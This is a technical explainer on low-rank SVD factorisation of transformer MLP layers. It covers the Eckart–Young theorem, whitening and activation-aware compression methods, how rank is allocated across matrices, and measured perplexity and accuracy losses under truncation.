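# Low-rank factorisation of transformer MLP layers: compression, interpretation and the effect of rank truncation on capability

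## What does it mean to factor an MLP layer into ranked components?

Low-rank factorisation means replacing one large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Researchers apply it to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, because most of what a transformer has learned is stored in large matrices. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into simple components and ranks them by size. Engineers delete the smallest components to make a model smaller. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, examine the components one at a time, or delete some of them to see what the model can no longer do. Both groups assume that the largest components hold the structure that matters for the model's behaviour. This assumption has to be tested by experiment, because the mathematics doesn't fully establish it.

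### The MLP layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which updates the residual stream in two steps. First, an attention layer moves information between positions. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately.

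When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, their MLP layer had two matrices. The input matrix A expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048. A nonlinear function called ReLU then set every negative number to zero, and the output matrix B brought the result back down to 512. Leaving out small constant terms:

MLP(x) = B · ReLU(A · x)

The 2,048 numbers in the middle are the hidden units.

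Most current models use three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried layers in which a gate matrix G and an up matrix U both expand the incoming vector. In the variant known as SwiGLU, the gate's output goes through a smooth nonlinear function, Swish. The layer multiplies the result, number by number, with the output of the up matrix, and a down matrix D shrinks the product back to the width of the residual stream:

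MLP(x) = D · (Swish(G · x) ⊙ (U · x))

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Shazeer cut the hidden width to two-thirds of its original size so that three matrices would use no more parameters or computation than two, and the model still predicted text better than with ReLU. He did not explain the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

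The MLP matrices hold most of the parameters in a transformer block, so anyone who wants to shrink a transformer has to deal with them. *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (2024) lists the gate and up matrices in Meta's Llama-2 7B as 11,008 by 4,096 and the down matrix as 4,096 by 11,008. Together they have about 135 million parameters per block, compared with 67 million in the attention layer, which gives the MLP two-thirds of the block. In Llama-3 8B, the hidden width is 14,336 and the MLP's share rises to about four-fifths.

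### Why the layer has no single SVD

A single SVD cannot decompose a whole MLP layer, because an SVD describes a linear map and no single matrix reproduces the layer. In a linear map, doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. A ReLU is not linear because it turns 1 into 1 but −1 into 0, where a linear map would have to give −1. Gated layers add a second nonlinearity by multiplying two functions of the same input.

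Without the nonlinear step, A and B would multiply into one matrix. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* that almost all the theory of how low-rank structure arises in training is limited to networks without nonlinear steps. For real MLP layers, the evidence is mostly experimental.

In practice, people factor the gate, up and down matrices separately. An error in the gate's output passes through Swish and multiplies any error in the up matrix's output, so the layer's error is not simply the sum of the three matrix errors. The gate and up components have input directions in the residual stream and output directions among the hidden units, while the down components have the reverse. This matters for reading the directions as words, because only those in the residual stream connect directly to the model's vocabulary.

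The layer can also be split into its hidden units, which keeps the nonlinear step in place. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each unit as a memory whose key is the unit's row of the input matrix and whose value is its column of the output matrix. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key, the nonlinear step turns each match into a strength, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those strengths.

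Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key, mostly shared wording in the lower layers and more often shared topics in the upper ones. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top predicted token matched the token that followed the fragment that most activated its key about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance but still low. A layer's output also combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

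The key-value account carries over to gated layers, where a unit's strength is the product of its gate and up numbers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares plain hidden units with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations (the vectors flowing through it) as a few active features at a time, and finds similar results for both. On Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers looking for properties such as sentiment scored 0.876 with the plain units and 0.879 with the autoencoder. A transformer with random weights scored 0.837, so this measure does not distinguish well even between trained and random models.

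SVD components each involve many of these memories. A component of the gate matrix generally has an output direction spread over all 11,008 hidden units, so deleting it shifts every unit's match slightly rather than erasing a single memory. Rotating the space of hidden units would leave the gate matrix's singular values unchanged but wreck the layer, because the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. The SVD of the matrix may therefore not divide the layer's computation into clean parts.

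### Ranked components and the Eckart–Young theorem

The SVD writes any matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term is a rank-one component with an input direction v, an output direction u and a size σ, called the singular value. The component measures how far an input vector x extends along v, multiplies that by σ, and outputs the result along u. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the singular values are numbered from largest to smallest, starting with σ₁. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix, which is at most 4,096 for a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix.

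Rank truncation keeps the k leading components, those with the largest singular values, and deletes the trailing ones. (Some methods rank the components by another measure, but the procedure is the same.)

The squared size of a matrix is the sum of the squares of its entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. For a matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1, this is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110. Keeping only the first component retains 100/110, or about 91%, of the squared size. Keeping the first two retains 109/110, or about 99%.

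Truncation looks attractive because of the Eckart–Young theorem. Among all matrices of rank k or less, the truncated SVD is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, so in the example no rank-one matrix can have a squared error below 9 + 1 = 10. Balzano and colleagues credit the result to Schmidt in 1907 or to Eckart and Young in 1936, and note that Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every measure of matrix size that rotations leave unchanged. They also note that when two singular values tie, their individual directions are not unique. Any perpendicular pair spanning the same plane works equally well, so there is little point in interpreting one direction by itself.

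The theorem concerns error in the weights. Error in the matrix's output also depends on the inputs, and the two match only when the inputs are spread equally in all directions. If the inputs to the example matrix typically measure 1 along the first input direction, 1 along the second and 20 along the third, the components contribute 10, 3 and 20 to the output. Deleting the third component then removes less than 1% of the squared size of the weights but about 79% of the squared size of the output. Compression methods can correct for this by whitening, which means rescaling the matrix with the statistics of its inputs before choosing components, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did in *SVD-LLM* (2024). Error in one matrix's output is still only an indirect measure of the change in the model's behaviour, because the model passes that output through a nonlinear step and many more layers.

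Replacing each weight matrix with the closest possible matrix of a lower rank can still leave a model useless. Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dobi-SVD*, used this direct truncation on LLaMA-7B's weight matrices. With 80% of the parameters remaining, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 20,061, and with 60% it reached 52,489. Guessing uniformly from the model's 32,000-token vocabulary would have scored 32,000.

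### Stable rank

Papers often use the stable rank to summarise how concentrated a matrix is. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the example this is 110/100 = 1.1, close to the value of 1 for a matrix with a single component. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) explains that the stable rank lies between 1 and the true rank, and equals the true rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank stays below 4/3 however large the matrix is.

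A matrix can have a low stable rank and still lose a lot when truncated hard. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 1.4, yet the 4,095 small components together hold 29% of the squared size, and nothing in the weights distinguishes one of them from another. For this reason, *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) chose where to truncate using effective rank instead of stable rank. Effective rank is based on entropy and gives more weight to the smaller singular values; it comes to about 2.1 for the 10, 3, 1 matrix. Cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, and cutting further damaged it sharply. The model in that test was trained specifically to have concentrated singular values, so ordinary models may not behave so well.

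Ipsen and Saibaba also show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can raise its stable rank to the maximum or lower it to the minimum. Whitening is such a multiplication, so a matrix whose raw weights look concentrated in a few components may look quite different once the inputs are taken into account.

### How many components must go before anything is saved

A rank-k factorisation replaces an m by n matrix, which has mn numbers, with two factors, m by k and k by n, which together have k(m + n). This saves space only when k is below mn/(m + n), which is about 2,985 for a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix. Deleting the smallest quarter of that matrix's components leaves 3,072, so the factors take about 3% more space than the original matrix. To save 20%, k must fall to about 2,388, which is 58% of full rank.

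| Matrix | Shape | Break-even k (share of full rank) | k for a 20% saving (share of full rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, Llama-2 7B | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,048 (50%) | 1,638 (40%) |
| MLP, Llama-2 7B | 4,096 × 11,008 | 2,985 (73%) | 2,388 (58%) |
| MLP, Llama-3 8B | 4,096 × 14,336 | 3,185 (78%) | 2,548 (62%) |
| MLP, original transformer | 512 × 2,048 | 409 (80%) | 327 (64%) |

Long, thin matrices can keep a larger fraction of their full rank than square ones before factoring stops saving parameters, which is an argument for factoring MLP layers first. *LORD* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and Rish, 2023) makes this argument for code-generating models. It also suggests giving the gate and up matrices a common input factor, since both take the same input vector. In Llama-2 7B, the pair would then count as one matrix of 4,096 by 22,016, and the break-even point would rise to 84% of full rank.

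Shrinking a matrix by factoring it does not always make the model faster, because the factored version needs two multiplications instead of one. Andriianov and colleagues found that their factored models ran faster than the originals only when processing large batches of inputs.

Papers use different measures of compression. In *Dobi-SVD*, a "compression ratio" of 0.4 means that 40% of the size remains, while in *Spectral Weight Decay*, "1.89× compression" means that the original was 1.89 times as large. Reporting the share of parameters kept, which is k(m + n)/mn for an m × n matrix factored at rank k, avoids this confusion.

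### Compression and interpretation

When the goal is to find what can be removed from a layer, only the product of the two factors matters. Infinitely many pairs of factors have the same product, because inserting any invertible k by k matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. An engineer compressing a model therefore has no reason to care whether the individual directions mean anything.

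Interpretability researchers study what each component does, so the directions matter most to them. The break-even calculation is irrelevant because their experiments do not need to save memory. They can delete a single component, or keep only ten, write the result back as a full-sized matrix and run the model. As a result, they tend to study different ranges of k from compression researchers, and a finding about the last 1% of components does not transfer to a model that has lost 40% of them.

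Beltrami (1873) and Jordan (1874) independently discovered the singular value decomposition, according to Stewart's *Note on the Name Singular Value Decomposition* (1987). It reached neural networks through speech recognition, where Xue, Li and Gong's *Restructuring of Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models with Singular Value Decomposition* (Interspeech 2013) used it to factor the weight matrices of networks that took too much computation to run. Slides from Microsoft (2014) give the example of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix cut to 192 components, which reduces the computation at runtime by 80%. Factoring worked less well on early transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. Reviewing that work, Kaushal and colleagues report that the weight matrices were not low-rank, and that factoring succeeded only on narrow tasks or with retraining afterwards.

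## Why does plain SVD truncation work badly, and how do compression methods choose components instead?

The weight matrices of trained transformers are generally far from low rank, so dropping their smallest components discards a substantial part of each matrix. The activations that enter and leave those matrices are much closer to low rank. Most recent compression methods therefore rank components by how much they contribute to a matrix's output on typical text, rather than by their size in the weights alone.

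### Flat weights and concentrated activations

*DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the singular values of BERT's matrices are spread fairly evenly. The leading half made up only about 60% of their sum, compared with 50% if they were all equal. Truncation error depends on the squares of these values, so dropping the trailing half would still lose a lot, about 31% of the sum of squares if the values within each half were equal.

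Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, compared weights and activations directly in DeiT-B, a transformer that classifies images. They ran the ImageNet validation set through the model and recorded the vectors entering and leaving two matrices in each of its 12 blocks, one of them the input matrix of the MLP layer. From these vectors they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Its eigenvalues measure the variation along a set of perpendicular directions, ranked from most to least. Yu and Wu counted how many directions it took to reach 90% of the total, and made a corresponding count for the singular values of the weights. The output activations needed a smaller share of their dimensions than either the input activations or the weights. (Covariance eigenvalues are squared quantities, so a fair comparison has to square the singular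 values too.)

Language models show the same pattern of high-rank weights and low-rank activations. Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024) observed it in current models and built their compression method on the difference in *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization*. In *Lillama*, Sy, Cerisara and Illina (2024) found that activations had a much lower stable rank than weights in Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-Mamba, the last of which is not a transformer.

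Stable rank is fairly weak evidence, though, because one dominant direction can keep it low however widely the rest of the variation is spread. Counting the directions needed to capture a high share of the variation is a stricter test. *DOTResize* (2025) used a 99% threshold on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both 4,096 dimensions wide. The count was far lower for Mistral than for Llama in many of the early layers, so concentration depends on the model and the depth. *DiaBlo* (2025) found low ranks at a 95% threshold, but only examined one randomly chosen block of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on school maths problems.

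A penalty during training can concentrate the singular values in fewer components. At one setting of the penalty used by Andriianov and colleagues, the average effective rank of a 257-million-parameter model fell by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on held-out text rose by 1.10%. But anyone compressing an existing model has to work with the weights it already has.

### How the inputs change the ranking

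The matrix W = diag(3, 1) multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, so its two components have singular values 3 and 1. If the mean squared value on typical text is 1 for the first input and 100 for the second, the first component contributes 3² × 1 = 9 to the mean squared output and the second contributes 1² × 100 = 100.

Plain truncation to rank one keeps the size-3 component and loses 100 of the 109 units, while ranking by contribution to the output keeps the size-1 component and loses 9.

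Reversals like this are likely when a weight matrix's singular values are similar in size. If they differ by a small factor while the inputs vary hundreds of times more in some directions than in others, the inputs largely determine which components matter.

A full-rank matrix can behave exactly like a low-rank one on some sets of inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a full-rank 5 by 5 matrix. No pair of thinner factors can reproduce it on every possible input, but two rank-2 factors give exactly the same outputs if all the inputs lie in a particular plane.

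### Whitening step by step

In *SVD-LLM*, Wang and colleagues choose components by their effect on the output. They first run calibration data through the original model, meaning a small sample of text used to measure its activations. Their sample was 256 passages from Wikipedia. Let X hold the recorded inputs to one matrix, with one column per token. The goal is to find the matrix W′ of rank k whose outputs on X are closest to the original ones:

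minimise ‖WX − W′X‖²

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries.

This error depends on the inputs only through C = XXᵀ, the second-moment matrix. The diagonal of C holds the total squared value of each input channel, and the other entries record how the channels vary together. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, write out the expansion, in which the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

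‖WX − W′X‖² = trace[(W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ]

The next step is to factor C into SSᵀ, where S is a square matrix. The Cholesky decomposition, a standard routine, finds a triangular S that does this. Substituting it gives:

‖WX − W′X‖² = ‖WS − W′S‖²

The problem is now to approximate a single matrix, WS. Since S is invertible, W′S can be any matrix of rank k, and the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The best choice is the truncated SVD of WS. Multiplying by S⁻¹ then undoes the rescaling:

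WS = UΣVᵀ

W′ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀS⁻¹

By the same theorem, the squared output error is the sum of the dropped squared singular values of WS:

‖WX − W′X‖² = σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²

Component i adds σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀS⁻¹X to the output. The output directions uᵢ are orthogonal, so the squared contributions add up. The rescaled inputs S⁻¹X have the identity as their second-moment matrix, which means they spread equally in all directions, so each squared contribution is exactly σᵢ².

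In the two-input example, averaging over tokens gives C = diag(1, 100) and S = diag(1, 10), so WS = diag(3, 10). The component for the second input now ranks first, with a singular value of 10. Dropping the component for the first input gives an error of 3² = 9, as before, and undoing the rescaling turns diag(0, 10) back into diag(0, 1).

In that example, whitening changes only the order of the components, because W handles the two inputs separately. In general, WS has different singular directions from W, so whitening changes the components themselves as well as their ranking. The new components' output directions are still perpendicular, but their input directions usually aren't. A researcher who interprets the singular directions of the raw weights is therefore studying different components from the ones a compression engineer keeps.

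The rescaling adds no computation when the model runs, because engineers multiply S⁻¹ into the right-hand factor before storing it. S is invertible only if the calibration inputs cover every direction, so Abbasi and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of C, which makes S invertible even when the inputs don't.

Other methods arrive at essentially the same approximation. Since (WS)(WS)ᵀ = (WX)(WX)ᵀ, the squared singular values of WS are the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix of the outputs, so whitened truncation keeps the k directions in which the matrix's output is largest. Yu and Wu find those directions directly from the outputs and replace W with the factors Uₖ and UₖᵀW, plus a constant that corrects for the average output. Chen and colleagues had already solved the same minimisation in 2021 by combining the SVDs of W and X. Apart from the correction for the average, the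 concentration that Yu and Wu measured in the outputs gives the loss from whitened truncation at each rank.

The optimality result holds for one matrix at a time and only on the calibration text. C can also be hard to estimate well. For the down matrix of Llama-2 7B, which has 11,008 inputs, C has about 60 million distinct entries, and a few unusual passages can distort them. Ji and colleagues split their calibration data into 32 groups and averaged the groups' covariance matrices. This barely changed how well the compressed model predicted text, whereas using more calibration samples generally helped.

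### Diagonal scaling in ASVD

ASVD (activation-aware SVD) is an earlier method with a simpler rescaling. It multiplies the weights for each input channel by the channel's average absolute activation on the calibration data, raised to a power α. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) gives 0.5 as the typical value of α. As in whitening, ASVD then takes the SVD of the rescaled matrix, truncates it and undoes the scaling.

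This protects the channels with large activations, but a singular value no longer equals the output error from deleting its component. In an example from Wang and colleagues, deleting a component with a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while deleting one with a singular value of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

One reason is that a power α below 1 understates the differences between channels. Suppose W = diag(4, 1), the first input is always 1 or −1, and the second is always 10 or −10. With α = 0.5, the scaling factors are 1 and about 3.2. ASVD then compares 4 with 3.2 and keeps the component for the first input, although it contributes 16 to the squared output and the other contributes 100. With α = 1, ASVD would keep the second component instead.

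No value of α lets ASVD account for correlations between channels, because its scaling matrix is diagonal. Suppose two input channels have the same distribution, with mean 0, mean square 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The weight matrix has a size-2 component that responds to the difference between the channels and a size-1 component that responds to their sum. Because the channels usually move together, the mean square is only 0.1 along the difference direction but 1.9 along the sum direction. The size-2 component therefore contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the output's mean square, and the size-1 component contributes 1.9. ASVD scales both channels equally, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and keeps the size-2 component. Whitening keeps the size-1 component, so it loses 0.4 of the total 2.3 instead of 1.9.

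Both methods reweight the matrix using only the inputs. *Language model compression with weighted low rank factorization* (Hsu, Hua and colleagues) instead weights the parameters by Fisher information, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's predictions.

### Errors that build up through the model

Whitening fits each matrix to the inputs it received in the original model. Compressing the earlier matrices changes those inputs, and errors can accumulate from block to block.

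*SVD-LLM* includes a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues ran the calibration text through the compressed model to get each matrix's new inputs X′, then recomputed the matrix's output-side factor by least squares while keeping the other factor fixed. They used this update only when removing 40% or more of the parameters.

Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, group compression methods by the error that they minimise, and propose a fourth kind:

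| Error minimised | What it compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W − W′‖² | The weights themselves | Plain SVD |
| ‖WX − W′X‖² | Outputs on the original inputs | DRONE, ASVD, SVD-LLM |
| ‖WX′ − W′X′‖² | Outputs on inputs from the partly compressed model | Dobi-SVD |
| ‖WX − W′X′‖² | The original output and the output on the new inputs | AA-SVD |

For example, suppose W multiplies its input by 2, and earlier compression has shrunk an input from 1 to 0.9. Dobi-SVD's target output is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which carries the earlier error forward. AA-SVD's target is the original output of 2, so the new matrix has to multiply by about 2.2.

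The solution adds one step to whitening. Sinha and Fleuret use linear regression to find the matrix, of any rank, that best predicts the original outputs from the new inputs:

M = WXX′ᵀ(X′X′ᵀ)⁻¹

They then whiten M using the second moments of X′, truncate it and undo the scaling. If the inputs have not changed, M equals W and the procedure is ordinary whitening. Regression can correct errors only with information still present in X′, so it can't recover what an earlier truncation removed completely. The matrices also have to be compressed in order, since X′ depends on everything upstream.

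Even with the right target, fitting each matrix separately ignores how their errors combine, which matters especially in gated MLP layers. Sinha and Fleuret therefore factor all the matrices in a block, then adjust the factors jointly to minimise the error in the block's output, keeping the earlier blocks frozen. This adjustment accounts for the nonlinearity, which the single-matrix formula leaves out.

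Sy and colleagues had already used a related approach in 2024, training low-rank factors by gradient descent to reproduce the original activations. They gave each compressed layer both the original inputs and the outputs of the previous compressed layer. Training on the original inputs alone was fast but levelled off early, while training on the compressed layers' outputs alone was slow because those outputs were full of errors at first. Adding the two losses gave fast training without the early plateau.

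Another option is to leave the early blocks uncompressed. In *ERC-SVD*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2025) compress only the last few blocks, which must then shrink more to meet the same overall target. If a 32-block model must lose 20% of its parameters, compressing only the last 16 blocks means removing 40% from each, and compressing only the last 8 means removing 80%. They choose the number of blocks that gives the smallest error at the end of the model. In every model family they tested, compressing only the first few blocks produced the largest errors.

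Sy and colleagues, however, found that compressing the lowest layers first gave about the same accuracy as starting from the top, or better. They trained their factors to match the original activations, which may have corrected errors in the early layers before they could spread. Which layers are best to compress may therefore depend on how well a method corrects its own errors.

Bai and colleagues also change the truncation. They keep slightly fewer whitened components than the budget allows, subtract the resulting matrix from W, and spend the rest of the budget on the leading plain-SVD components of the difference. For an MLP matrix in Llama-2 7B, about 149 components would come from the difference. They prove that the combined matrix is closer to the original weights than whitened truncation at the same rank. Its outputs on the calibration data can't be closer to the original outputs,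 because whitened truncation already minimises that error for a given rank. Any benefit must come from text that the calibration sample represents badly, or from effects beyond the single matrix.

### Dividing the rank budget among matrices

Someone compressing a model also has to decide how many components to keep in each matrix. The simplest rule is to keep the same share of parameters in every matrix, but some matrices tolerate much more truncation than others. Ji and colleagues compressed one type of matrix at a time in Llama-2 7B. Removing 60% of the parameters from either the query or the key matrices, which determine how strongly positions attend to one another, raised perplexity by no more than 2%. The value matrices, which supply the content that attention moves, have the same number of parameters, but removing less than 5% of them raised perplexity sharply. This is less surprising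 given that factorising a square matrix saves parameters only if more than half of its components are deleted.

Even after whitening, singular values measure only the error in one matrix's output. The same amount of error may matter much more in one part of the model than in another, so singular values alone can't determine how to allocate rank across matrices.

Several methods measure the effect on the whole model instead. Yu and Wu compress one matrix at a time to a range of ranks and measure how much the model's output distribution changes. They then use a greedy algorithm to choose a combination of ranks that fits the parameter budget and keeps the total change low. ASVD does something similar using perplexity. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, criticise ASVD's search for trying only ten compression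 levels and for testing each matrix while the others are uncompressed. Yu and Wu's method also assumes that a matrix's sensitivity does not depend on the ranks chosen for other matrices.

Ji and colleagues test whole combinations of ranks. To keep the search manageable, they give similar matrices the same compression rate, which leaves either 5 or 20 numbers to choose. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the combinations tried so far to select the next one.

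Xu used only the weights to predict how much accuracy models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families would lose when compressed. The predictor was the average stable rank multiplied by the share of parameters kept. For MLP matrices compressed with ASVD, the predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual losses in cases left out of the fit. With plain SVD, the best formula Xu tried reached only 0.30. Weight statistics seem to be useful for predicting the damage mainly when the compression method already accounts for the inputs.

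#### Choosing individual components with gradients

Abbasi and colleagues don't set the ranks in advance. They consider the components of all the matrices together and delete them one by one, using an estimate of how each deletion would change the model's prediction loss on the calibration data. If G is the gradient of that loss with respect to W, deleting whitened component i changes the loss by approximately:

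−σᵢ · uᵢᵀHvᵢ, where H = G(S⁻¹)ᵀ

Deleting a component with a large singular value can have a small predicted effect on the loss, and the reverse is also possible. The predicted change in loss can also be negative, meaning that deleting the component should reduce the loss.

The algorithm still deletes each matrix's components from smallest to largest, so the candidates at each step are the smallest remaining component of each matrix. It keeps a running total of the predicted changes in loss. When the total is zero or negative, it deletes the candidate with the smallest predicted increase. When the total is positive, it deletes the candidate with the smallest predicted decrease.

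For example, suppose three matrices have candidates with predicted changes of +0.02, +0.05 and −0.03. The algorithm deletes the +0.02 component first. The total is now positive, so it deletes the −0.03 component next (unless the first matrix's new candidate has a smaller predicted decrease), bringing the total to −0.01. Deletion continues until the model is small enough, and each matrix's rank is the number of components it has left.

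These predictions are reliable only for small changes, but compression deletes thousands of components, so the actual loss can change even when the predicted total stays near zero. In a well-trained model the gradient is often close to zero, so the curvature of the loss, which some other methods use to rank components, may matter more. Abbasi and colleagues offer an optional correction after truncation, which moves each matrix along its gradient to recover the estimated loss and then truncates it again.

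#### Learning which components to keep

Sundrani and colleagues use training to set the ranks. They attach an on-off switch to every singular value and train only the switches, freezing the rest of the model. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is strictly on or off, so they use a smooth, randomised approximation during training. They train on 3,000 Wikipedia documents with a loss that has three terms. The first penalises differences from the original model's activations in the middle layer and just before the final output, the second rewards turning switches off, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring switches.

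After training, each switch becomes fully on or off. If a matrix has lost only a few components, Sundrani and colleagues restore it in full, because its rank is still above the break-even point or too close to it.

The switches can keep any set of components, so in principle the method could test whether the leading ones are worth keeping. However, training starts with higher switch values for larger singular values, and the penalty on differences between neighbouring switches favours unbroken runs. If the trained switches mostly keep leading components, this is partly due to the setup.

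#### Keeping some columns whole

Some parts of a matrix may be hard to approximate with any small set of components. Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the output error for each column of a truncated matrix and found that a minority had much larger errors than the rest. Their method, *CPSVD*, stores those columns exactly and factors only the others.

Keeping whole columns leaves fewer parameters for components. For the down matrix of Llama-2 7B with 80% of its parameters kept, dropping one component makes room for about nine columns. As more columns are kept, each new one prevents less error, and the components dropped to make room are more important. Xv and colleagues search for the number of columns that minimises total error.

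They also shift compression within each block towards the matrices with smaller relative errors. *Beyond Uniform SVD* (Xv, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method, Duo-SVD, which allocates compression across the whole model by solving a single optimisation problem. The allocation is based on how much disturbing each matrix changes the model's behaviour.

In the first block of LLaMA-7B, with 20% of the parameters removed, preserving columns cut the error by more than 90% for the attention output matrix, about a third for the MLP's down matrix, and no more than 10% for the other matrices. In the key-value account of Geva and colleagues, each column of the down matrix is the value vector of one hidden unit. The result for that matrix suggests that truncation damages some structure that is specific to individual hidden units and that a limited number of shared directions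 can't capture well.

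## How fast does performance fall as components are removed?

Most SVD methods seriously damage a model by the time they have removed a fifth of its parameters, unless it is retrained afterwards. The damage depends on the model, the method and the test. Perplexity starts rising early and climbs at an increasing rate, while multiple-choice scores fall more slowly and level off at chance level. A compressed model can therefore look usable on standard benchmarks after losing much of its ability to predict text.

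### Five methods under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to combine because researchers use different tests and define compression ratio differently, and some count savings from lower-precision storage along with savings from removing components. To get round this, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOWRANKARENA*, retested five methods under the same conditions: ASVD, SVD-LLM, Dobi-SVD, Basis Sharing and MoDeGPT. Basis Sharing gives several layers a common set of basis vectors. MoDeGPT factors pairs of matrices together and partly uses decompositions other than the SVD.

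Shao and colleagues compressed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to fixed fractions of their original parameter count, without retraining them or changing their numerical precision. They measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia (WikiText-2) and web pages (C4), and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense. Each method used its default number of calibration passages, from 32 for ASVD to 256 for three of the others. Because all the passages came from WikiText-2, C4 is the better test of general language modelling.

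The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Share kept | Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Original model | 6.24 | 9.10 | 0.716 |
| 80% | MoDeGPT | 9.01 | 17.68 | 0.590 |
| 80% | Basis Sharing | 15.61 | 54.36 | 0.561 |
| 80% | SVD-LLM | 14.83 | 80.94 | 0.516 |
| 80% | Dobi-SVD | 557 | 1,008 | 0.355 |
| 80% | ASVD | 2,011 | 1,282 | 0.353 |
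| 60% | MoDeGPT | 24.50 | 51.82 | 0.504 |
| 60% | Basis Sharing | 82.96 | 461 | 0.396 |
| 60% | SVD-LLM | 200 | 1,188 | 0.360 |
| 60% | Dobi-SVD | 988 | 1,529 | 0.349 |
| 60% | ASVD | 22,685 | 14,186 | 0.351 |

Perplexity and multiple-choice results diverge most clearly for SVD-LLM with 80% of the parameters kept, which leaves about 62% of the components in each MLP matrix. Its C4 perplexity was nearly nine times the original, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 11% to 1.2%. But it still had 72% of its original multiple-choice score. With 60% of the parameters kept, that score was at the level of guessing.

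On WikiText-2, the same 80% model's perplexity was only 2.4 times the original model's. Calibrating and testing on Wikipedia text alone would have hidden most of the performance loss.

MoDeGPT did best on this model, but its result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping only each matrix's leading components. Its lead was large enough that it stayed ahead when Shao and colleagues calibrated on C4 instead. Basis Sharing and SVD-LLM were close, and their order on a combined quality score reversed with that change.

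### The shape of the curve

The same method can damage one model far more than another. With 80% kept, ASVD multiplied C4 perplexity by 1.5 on Llama-1-7B, 1.7 on Qwen3-8B and 2.1 on Llama-2-7B, but by 141 on Llama-3.1-8B. SVD-LLM multiplied it by 2.3 to 2.9 on the first three models and by 8.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but a degradation curve measured on an older Llama model is a poor guide to a newer one.

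For Llama-2-7B, they measured five levels of compression. Basis Sharing gave the most regular curve:

| Share kept | Perplexity, C4 | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.11 | 0.666 |
| 80% | 16.42 | 0.545 |
| 70% | 25.65 | 0.484 |
| 60% | 46.35 | 0.436 |
| 50% | 109 | 0.389 |
| 40% | 271 | 0.357 |

Perplexity grew by a factor of 1.6 from 80% to 70% and by a factor of 2.5 from 50% to 40%. Accuracy fell less in the second step (0.032) than in the first (0.061), because accuracy was already low by then.

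Perplexity and multiple-choice scores can also rank methods differently. With half of Llama-2-7B's parameters kept, MoDeGPT had a C4 perplexity of 331, three times that of Basis Sharing, but a higher multiple-choice average (0.448 against 0.389).

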